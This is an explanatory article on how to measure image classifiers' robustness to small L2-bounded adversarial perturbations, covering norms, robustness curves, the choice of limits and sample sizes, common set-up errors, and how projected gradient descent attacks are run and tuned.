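# Measuring how well image classifiers resist adversarial perturbations of limited L2 size

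## What an L2 robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel photographs that someone has altered very slightly to cause an error. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. A robustness test measures how large the perturbation has to be before the classifier returns the wrong label. An L2 test measures that size as Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points.

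*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. Work on neural networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example" and framed the search for one as a problem about L2 distance. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the cause was the largely linear behaviour of networks. Most of the defences that followed were broken. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced new attacks that succeeded against it on every image tried. Failures like this made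 the testing of defences a research subject in its own right.

### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The grey images of handwritten digits in the MNIST data set are 28 by 28 pixels, so each has 784 numbers. Colour images have three numbers per pixel, so the 32 by 32 pictures in CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten kinds of object, have 3,072. Dividing each number by the largest possible brightness puts them all between 0 and 1. The whole list, written x, is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. Moving the point a short distance changes the picture slightly.

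The network uses x to compute one score, called a logit, for each class, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The loss measures how badly the network has done on an image. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If the first class is the true one in the example above, the loss is 0.41. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the second class now has the highest logit, so the label is wrong, and the loss rises to 0.87.

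The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image in a way that increases the loss, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss.

### The size of a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. It counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label, every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, and δ is small. The L2 norm makes "small" precise:

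$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$$

where d is the number of values in the image. The main alternative is the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one value and ignores how many values change.

The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white has an L2 norm of 1 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 has an L2 norm of 1.4 (0.05 times the square root of 784) and an L-infinity norm of 0.05. An L2 limit lets the attacker choose between changing a few pixels a lot and changing every pixel slightly, while an L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel regardless of how many others change.

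A given L2 norm allows a smaller change per pixel value when the image is larger. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a standard network labels "microwave" after a perturbation of L2 norm 0.7. That network takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a norm of 0.7 is about 0.0014 per value, roughly a third of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image file.

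Neither norm accurately measures what people see, and real attackers don't have to stay within a limit on either. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such limits highly restrictive as a model of real threats. They still defend them, because a precise limit lets others refute a claim of robustness, and because a classifier that fails under small L2 changes will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. However, a classifier that withstands small L2 changes may still fail under looser ones.

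### From distances to a robustness curve

There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. In the first, the evaluator fixes a perturbation limit ε, and the attacker looks for any adversarial example with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack is the robust accuracy at ε. In the second, there is no limit, and the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The L2 norm of that perturbation is the image's minimum distance, which is 0 if the classifier already mislabels the unperturbed image.

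The second problem contains the answers to the first. An image survives at limit ε exactly when its minimum distance is greater than ε, so robust accuracy at any limit is a matter of counting. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, with $d^\star(x)$ for the minimum distance and N for the number of images,

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d^\star(x)>\varepsilon}{N}.$$

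Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy, the share of unchanged images that the classifier labels correctly, and steps down each time ε reaches another image's minimum distance.

Suppose five images have minimum distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The classifier already gets the first one wrong, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a limit of 0.5, only the images at 0.7 and 1.1 are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which leaves out images that were already wrong. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. A weaker attack might do equally well on four of the images but find nothing smaller than 0.6 for the third, where 0.4 was possible. Measured robust accuracy would then be 60%.

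| Limit ε | True robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under the weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

The weaker attack gives a figure of 60% at a limit of 0.5, where the true figure is 40%. It gives the correct figures at 0.3 and 0.65, so an evaluator who tested only at those limits would not notice the error. It also raises the measured median distance from 0.4 to 0.6 and the mean, which equals the area under the curve, from 0.48 to 0.52.

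### Why the error runs one way

All the errors in that table overestimate robustness, because an attack can't underestimate it for the images under test. When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by measuring δ, running the classifier on x + δ, and looking at the label. The minimum distance is then at most the norm of δ. When an attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the attack may have searched badly, and the output looks the same in both cases. The distance an attack returns is therefore never below the true minimum, and the measured curve lies on or above the true curve.

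A good robustness score is ambiguous. A model that keeps 60% of its accuracy under attack might be more robust than one that keeps 40%, or the attack on it might have been weaker. Further searching for adversarial perturbations can lower the 60% figure but never raise it.

Nobody knows how large the overestimate is for most networks, because the true distances are unknown. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using a network small enough to analyze exactly, with three layers, fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy on MNIST. They took ten images, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, and then used the verification program Reluplex to search for the provably smallest perturbation. They measured perturbations in the L-infinity and L1 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes)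 because Reluplex could not handle L2. Under L-infinity, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases, and the smallest perturbation was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found. In many cases the gap was 30% or 40%. The attack had followed the gradient into a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere, and starting from randomly shifted points did not help much.

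An average error of 12% on a tiny network is fairly reassuring, but results on larger networks are less so. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) compared a new attack with three established ones under the L2 norm. On networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, and on some with provable guarantees, the established attacks overestimated L2 robustness, in places by a large margin. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) modified networks so that an adversarial example was certain to exist within the limit, then tested whether the attacks from each defence's original evaluation could find it. For 11 of 13 published defences, all designed for L-infinity limits, the original evaluation failed this test.

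### The case with an exact answer

No search is necessary for a linear classifier with two classes. It computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sign of f decides the label, so the boundary between the classes is the set of points where f is zero. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in higher dimensions.

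To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy $w\cdot\delta=-f(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|w\cdot\delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality only when δ points along w or directly against it. Any δ that reaches the boundary therefore has a norm of at least

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

attains it. This is the perpendicular from the point to the boundary.

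With w = (3, 4), b = −3.4 and x = (0.9, 0.8), the score is 2.7 + 3.2 − 3.4 = 2.5. The norm of w is 5, so the distance is 0.5. The perturbation is −(2.5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.3, −0.4), which gives the boundary point (0.6, 0.4), where the score is 1.8 + 1.6 − 3.4 = 0. The label flips only just beyond that point, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) lengthens the final perturbation by 2%. The formula also assumes that the boundary point is a valid image. If one of its coordinates had been below 0 or above 1, the real minimum distance would have been larger.

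With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own distance, which is the gap between its score and the current top score divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The smallest of these is the minimum distance.

The same geometry shows why random noise makes a poor test. Only the part of δ that lies along w changes the score. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given vector, so noise has to be about √d times as long as the best perturbation to change the score by the same amount. For MNIST that factor is 28. Deep networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a small network with two hidden layers. Adversarial perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 1.6 made it misclassify every image, while Gaussian noise with a norm of about 2.8 caused no errors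 and noise with a norm of about 8.4 caused a 5% error rate. Random sampling can estimate average accuracy from a few thousand images, but it can't estimate worst-case accuracy because it almost never hits the perturbed images that cause errors.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many networks are linear in pieces. Their basic unit, the ReLU, passes a positive input through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between those two states, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The image space therefore splits into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the network is a linear classifier, for which the minimum distance is easy to compute. Croce and colleagues point out that solving the problem in every region and keeping the smallest answer would give the true minimum distance. There are far too many regions to do this, and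 their attack checks 400 or 500 of them per run.

Finding the exact minimum distance in a ReLU network is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that always finds it is unlikely to exist. An algorithm that did so in time polynomial in the size of the network would also give fast solutions to many well-known problems that are widely believed to have none. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for the L1 norm, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons, unless P = NP.

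Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that some networks with a single hidden layer stay hard to verify exactly after random noise has shifted every weight. The difficulty therefore doesn't always depend on a contrived arrangement of weights that a little noise would destroy. The theorem is about the worst networks an adversary could pick, and the networks people train may well be easier to verify.

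The remaining option is to approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example from below and above. Proofs of robustness give a distance below which no adversarial example exists, and attacks give a distance at which one does. Many attacks treat the network as linear near the current point, using the gradient in place of w, then take a step, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool this way, using the linear formula above for each step, but they do not guarantee that it ends at the nearest boundary point.

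### Targets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted perturbations across all wrong labels, so the targeted distance for an image is never less than the untargeted distance and can be much greater. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random, and only the result for the easiest class corresponds to the minimum distance as defined here. Scionis and colleagues use targets only to guide the search, steering the attack towards a likely wrong class but accepting any misclassification.

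Attacks also differ in what the attacker can learn about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights, so can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker can submit images and read the class scores, while in a decision-based attack the attacker gets only the predicted label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) adds transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one.

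Robustness tests normally assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A simpler reason is that the minimum distance depends only on the classifier and the image, so an attacker's access changes only how hard that distance is to find. A white-box attacker can also use any attack that requires less access, so if a decision-based attack finds a smaller perturbation than a white-box attack found on the same image, the white-box attack missed the minimum.

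## Choosing the limit, the images and the test conditions

Before running an attack, an evaluator must decide how large a perturbation to allow, which images to attack, and how to connect the model to the attack code. Papers often describe these choices in only a line or two, but a mistake in them can change the score more than a better attack would.

### The customary limits

Most L2 tests set ε to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used both as reference limits and introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that became the standard test. Scionis and colleagues still used both limits as references in 2026. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, set an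 L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. For ImageNet it set only an L-infinity limit, 4/255.

Neither L2 limit seems to come from a study of human vision. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 0.314 on CIFAR-10, and some of the networks that Croce and colleagues attacked in their 2019 work on overestimated robustness had been trained at only 0.1. In June 2019, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* called 0.5 the "relatively standard benchmark" for CIFAR-10. It set its other limits by scaling 0.5 up roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the scaled limit is 7 times 0.5, or 3.5. The paper used 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet,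 a version with a few broad classes, and 3 for the full data set. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) used 3.0 for both.

The limit of 3.0 therefore looks like the CIFAR-10 limit scaled up and rounded down. *Image Synthesis* did not search for better values because computing power was limited, and it reported almost the same results from a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0. Those similar results are a fair reason not to worry about the exact limit when the aim is to generate images, as it was there, but a weaker one in a robustness test, where doubling ε can change the score a great deal.

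The limit for MNIST is less settled. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used 1.5, while *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) went up to 4.5 and noted that the perturbed digits could confuse even people.

An attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change each value by ε divided by the square root of the number of values. The attacker can instead concentrate the perturbation on a few values. Changing k values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of √k, so a limit of ε allows ε² such changes, rounded down.

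| Data set | Values per image | L2 limit | Change per value, spread evenly | Values changed fully from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.5 | 13.7/255 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 9 |

The square-root rule is meant to keep the limit per pixel value the same across datasets. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet limits are nearly equal, but the MNIST limit is about six times larger.

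### Converting between norms

Readers often want to know how an L2 limit compares with the more common L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For an image with d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its L-infinity norm, where d is the number of values in the image, and it reaches this maximum when every value changes by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, an L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows up to 6.1, about twice the usual 3.0.

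Neither an L2 limit of 0.5 nor an L-infinity limit of 8/255 is stricter overall, because each permits perturbations that the other forbids. The L2 limit lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, 16 times as much as the L-infinity limit allows. A model that withstands every perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image must also withstand every L-infinity perturbation up to 2.3/255 on that image, but it may still fail at 8/255. Robustness at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an L2 norm of 0.031. These guarantees are too weak to be of much use, so an evaluator who wants an L2 figure has to run an L2 attack.

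### Does L2 size track what people see?

Norms are usually criticized for overstating how visible some changes are and understating others. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a photograph slightly gives a large norm, though people barely notice the rotation. Removing an important edge or changing one pixel can give a small norm and still change what people see, and two images from different classes can be very close together.

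Experiments on people support the complaint. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked for a measure that matched people's judgements of when a changed image became just noticeably different. No pixel norm did, though the 3-norm, which cubes the changes where L2 squares them, came closest, but still with a lot of variation. Structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) and distances inside a neural network also failed. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also say that the norms don't correlate with human judgement. They collected people's ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen possible replacements.

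The L2 size of a perturbation is relevant to how visible it is. Doubling a given perturbation doubles the change to every pixel (until some reach black or white), which can hardly make it less visible. But L2 size is unreliable for comparing the visibility of different kinds of change, such as faint noise and a small rotation. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measured how visible several kinds were, including L2 and L-infinity perturbations, spatial distortions and recolouring. Across these kinds, visibility correlated well with a distance called LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network. LPIPS may also misjudge some changes, and a limit on it is harder to enforce than a limit on a sum of squares.

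For a robustness test, the more serious charge is that a small-norm change can alter the true class, because then the classifier would be right to change its answer. At the customary limits this seems rare on colour images. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, at a norm of 1.73, which is over three times the CIFAR-10 limit. The ImageNet limit would pay for three such pixels out of 50,176, and few people would take the photograph for something else. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* also produced images at limits of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Restricted ImageNet, and states that changes of that size can truly alter the class. Those figures are roughly 9 and 13 times the customary limits. (They mark sizes at which the class can change, and smaller changes might sometimes be enough.)

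On MNIST the corresponding figure was 4, less than three times 1.5, so the objection is stronger there. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wanted a model that fails only when the perturbation is large and makes sense to people. They found that most adversarial examples for their model lay towards the point where a person would also begin to see another digit. A low score at a large MNIST limit may therefore not reflect a flaw in the model.

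The RobustBench paper defends the norm on three grounds. The limits are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. Resistance to small changes is a "necessary but not sufficient" form of robustness. Models trained for it have also proved useful for other purposes, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. The third point is a reason to build such models but has little bearing on how to measure them. The first two seem right, because if people still see a cat, the label "truck" is an error, whatever the best measure of visibility is. But they don't address the complaint about rotations, since a score at a limit of 0.5 gives no information about how the model handles a rotated picture.

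### Setting a limit for other data

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. They instead raised ε for each model until accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. This suits their purpose of comparing norms at equal attack strength, but it can't rank models by robust accuracy because every model ends up at the same fraction of its clean accuracy. The ε required for each model would itself be a score, however.

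Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, recommend testing a range of limits. At the lower end, a model trained on adversarial examples of that size should be about as accurate on clean images as an ordinary model. At the upper end, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of models trained against it or confuse people. Their L2 limits run from 150 to 4,800 for pixel values from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to 0.59 to 18.8 for pixel values from 0 to 1. This range includes the customary 3.0. Testing a range also helps because the ranking of two models may change as ε grows.

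Another check on the limit ε requires no model. If two images with different true labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. Any classifier gives that midpoint a single label, so none can be robust on both images at that limit.

### How many images to attack

Attacks are slow, so evaluators often test a sample. Robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

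$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

the formula that pollsters use for a yes-or-no question. At 70% robust accuracy this is about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on 10,000. The 95% interval is about twice as wide in each direction, so a result of 70% on 1,000 images is compatible with anything from 67% to 73%.

Croce and Hein attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 images for each data set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed random sample of 2,500 CIFAR test images. The 2019 paper by Croce, Rauber and Hein used the first 500 images in its CIFAR-10 tests, which gives a standard error of 2 percentage points when accuracy is 70%. The first images in a file are a representative sample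 only if the file is in no particular order.

Robust accuracy measured on a very small sample can be off by several percentage points. In a worked example in the RobustBench software's documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, under an L-infinity limit, and get a robust accuracy of 52%. The full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images gives 59.53% for the same model. Two of the attacks can't find more adversarial examples than all four on the same images, so the lower figure must come from the choice of images. With 50 images, the standard error is 7 percentage points.

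Comparisons between models are more precise when both are tested on the same images. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only model A withstands the attack on 40, only model B withstands it on 20, and the two have the same result on the rest. A then leads by 2 points. Only the 60 images on which the models disagree affect this difference, and its standard error is about 0.8 points. Treating the scores as two independent samples would give a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to distinguish the lead from chance.

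The evaluator must also say which images are used to calculate robust accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counts only those that the model classifies correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-100 that was 7,592 of 10,000 for one network and 8,212 for another. If 70% of each group were still classified correctly after an attack, robust accuracy over the whole test set would be 53% for the first network and 57% for the second. It is sensible to save time by skipping images that the model already gets wrong, as long as they count as failures in the final figure.

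### Set-up errors

Unlike a weak attack, a mistake in the set-up can make the score too high or too low, and the program usually finishes without reporting an error.

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels run from 0 to 255 while ε is 0.5 | The attacker gets 1/255 of the intended limit | Accuracy under attack is almost equal to clean accuracy; the largest pixel value is 255 |
| Normalisation happens outside the model | The attack measures δ in the wrong units | The norm of δ, recomputed on the original pixels, doesn't match ε |
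| Dropout stays on | The model's output is partly random | The same image gives different logits on each pass; clean accuracy is below the published figure |
| Rounding to 8 bits after the attack | Part of δ disappears | Some adversarial examples stop working once saved and reloaded |
| Resizing after the attack | Blending neighbouring pixels weakens δ | The attacked images differ in size from the network's input; accuracy on the resized copies is higher than the attack reported |

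Many networks expect normalised images, which are made by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, distances become four times as large, so a limit of 0.5 in normalised units is only 0.125 in pixel values, and the model looks more robust than it is. If the attack code also forces all values into the range from 0 to 1, every below-average value becomes 0, and the model may fail because of this damage to the image. Making normalisation the first layer of the model avoids both problems.

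Dropout switches off random units during training, and the evaluator should disable it before testing. Defences that use randomness on purpose need different attacks.

Rounding can undo an L2 perturbation because the change to each value is often very small. Storing an image in 8 bits moves each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. If the rounding errors are uniformly distributed, their combined L2 norm is about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on a 224 by 224 colour image. If Rony and colleagues' "microwave" perturbation were spread perfectly evenly, it would change each value by less than half a brightness step, and rounding would remove it. Rounding is most likely to undo attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

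Resizing can alter results even without an attack. RobustBench also ranks models on photographs with ordinary damage such as fog or blur. Its ImageNet test used to enlarge these images from 224 by 224 pixels to 256 by 256, then crop them back to 224 by 224. Removing this unnecessary step in May 2022 swapped the top two models in the ranking.

Reproducing the published clean accuracy with the same code that the attack will use catches several of these errors. AutoAttack also prints the largest perturbation it made, the number of invalid values, and the highest and lowest pixel values. In an L2 run with a limit of 0.5, the largest perturbation should be no more than 0.5, and the pixel values should lie between 0 and 1. Reloading the saved images and classifying them again is another useful check.

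### Models that a standard test can't judge

Standard attacks fail on some models that are not actually hard to fool, so RobustBench admits only models that meet three conditions. Anyone about to run a standard attack can use these conditions as a checklist.

- **The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero.** A model that first rounds its input to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Attacks that work without gradients tend to be weaker. An evaluator can put a smooth stand-in for the rounding step into the gradient calculation, but has to design it for each model.
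- **The same image always gives the same output.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and weakens standard attacks. It also blurs the definition of robust accuracy, since the model may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
- **Classifying an image doesn't involve solving an optimisation problem.** Some defences run a search of their own on every input. Computing gradients through that search is very difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need a loss function built for the particular defence.

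Croce and colleagues admit these rules may bias the ranking, and they promise to relax them if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear. They preferred trustworthy scores for fewer models to badly inflated scores for all. An excluded model may still be robust, and the software's documentation makes an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees, some of which rely on randomness. But a high AutoAttack score for a model that breaks one of the rules is poor evidence of robustness until someone has tested the model with an attack designed for it.

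## Running projected gradient descent under an L2 limit

Once an evaluator has chosen the limit and the images, the first attack to run is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD changes the image in steps that increase the loss. Whenever a step takes the perturbation past the limit, PGD scales the perturbation back down to the limit.

### The update

The perturbations with an L2 norm of at most ε form a ball centred on the original image. PGD starts at the centre, or at a random point inside the ball, and repeats four operations:

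1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ and divide it by its own L2 norm, which leaves a direction of length 1.
2. Add α times that direction to δ, where α is the step size.
3. If the norm of δ is now greater than ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.
4. Replace any value of x + δ below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, then recompute δ.

In formulas,

$$u=\delta+\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad v=u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\right),\qquad \delta_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{clip}(x+v,\,0,\,1)-x.$$

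For a short step, moving along the gradient increases the loss more than any other move of length α. The division in the first operation makes every step the same length. Without it, a step size of 0.2 would move the image by 1 where the gradient is (3, 4) and by 0.0001 where it is (0.0003, 0.0004). The L-infinity version of PGD uses the sign of each gradient entry instead, so changing ε alone doesn't turn an L-infinity attack into an L2 attack.

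In a two-pixel example, the image is x = (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 0.5, the step size is 0.2, and the gradient always points along (3, 4). Normalising the gradient gives (0.6, 0.8), so each step adds (0.12, 0.16). After two steps the perturbation δ is (0.24, 0.32), with a norm of 0.4. The third step takes it to (0.36, 0.48), whose norm of 0.6 is over the limit, and multiplying by 0.5/0.6 brings it back to (0.3, 0.4). The perturbed image is (0.8, 0.9), which needs no clipping. A fourth step takes δ to (0.42, 0.56), and scaling returns it to (0.3, 0.4). The gradient does keep one direction on a linear two-class model, where this end point is the strongest perturbation the limit allows. On a deep network the direction changes as the image changes, so PGD may keep moving along the surface of the ball after reaching it.

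Clipping after scaling can't push the perturbation back over the limit. Every original pixel value is already between 0 and 1, so clipping never increases the size of any entry of δ, and the norm can't grow. For example, if the attack raises a pixel from 0.9 to 1.2, clipping sets it to 1 and shrinks the change from 0.3 to 0.1. Clipping before scaling is also safe, because scaling then moves the image along a straight line between two valid images.

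However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that neither scaling first nor clipping first generally gives the closest allowed point. With x = (0.9, 0.5), a limit of 0.5 and an unscaled δ of (0.6, 0.8), scaling gives (0.3, 0.4) and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.41. The closest allowed point is (0.1, 0.49), which uses the whole limit. Further steps of 0.2 in the same direction raise the second entry to about 0.47, recovering most of the shortfall. *Mind the box* (2021) finds that the valid pixel range matters most for L1 attacks, where the usual limit is 12, and less for L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5.

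The evaluator should check the label after every step and count the attack as successful if any step produced a wrong one, because the final image may be classified correctly even when an earlier one wasn't. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, runs all its steps without checking for success along the way.

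### Step size and number of steps

The step size times the number of steps has to be well above ε. *DRIFT* (2025) used 40 steps of ε/10 at an L2 limit of 1. That allows a path of up to 4ε, enough to reach the surface of the L2 ball and then move around on it. Ten steps of ε/100 could cover at most a tenth of the distance from the center to the surface.

If PGD is weaker than a single-step attack, its step size may be badly chosen. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, on tabular cybersecurity data under L-infinity limits, PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than the fast gradient sign method, which goes straight to the limit in one step. PGD got stronger as the step size grew, and was stronger than the single-step attack at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

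Steps can also be too long, so that the attack keeps jumping over good points. No fixed size is ideal throughout a run, because the search should start with long steps and finish with short ones. In their AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step, the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely short, and extremely short steps did no better in the end. Running 1,000 steps of PGD is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong. A simple remedy is to shrink the step on a schedule, for instance $\alpha_i=\varepsilon(1+\cos(\pi i/100))$ over 100 steps, which starts near 2ε and falls to zero.

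### Why cross-entropy can fail

PGD can climb any loss, and most people use cross-entropy because they already have it from training. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class i, $p_i$ for its probability, and y for the true class. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla\mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i .$$

When the model is very confident in the true class, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so all the weights in this sum are tiny. Normalising the gradient would fix that if computers had unlimited precision, but in the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the top logit leads the next by 200, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD stays where it is.

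The gradient becomes wrong well before that. With a lead of 20, $p_y$ falls short of 1 by about two billionths, too little for single precision to represent, so it rounds to exactly 1. The true-class term then disappears from the gradient while the others remain, and PGD moves in the wrong direction.

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 would not change any label or minimum distance, but it could stop a cross-entropy attack completely. Croce and Hein found a similar effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, which they tested under an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 78.9%, whatever the step size, while PGD on a loss made from the logits reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much stronger.

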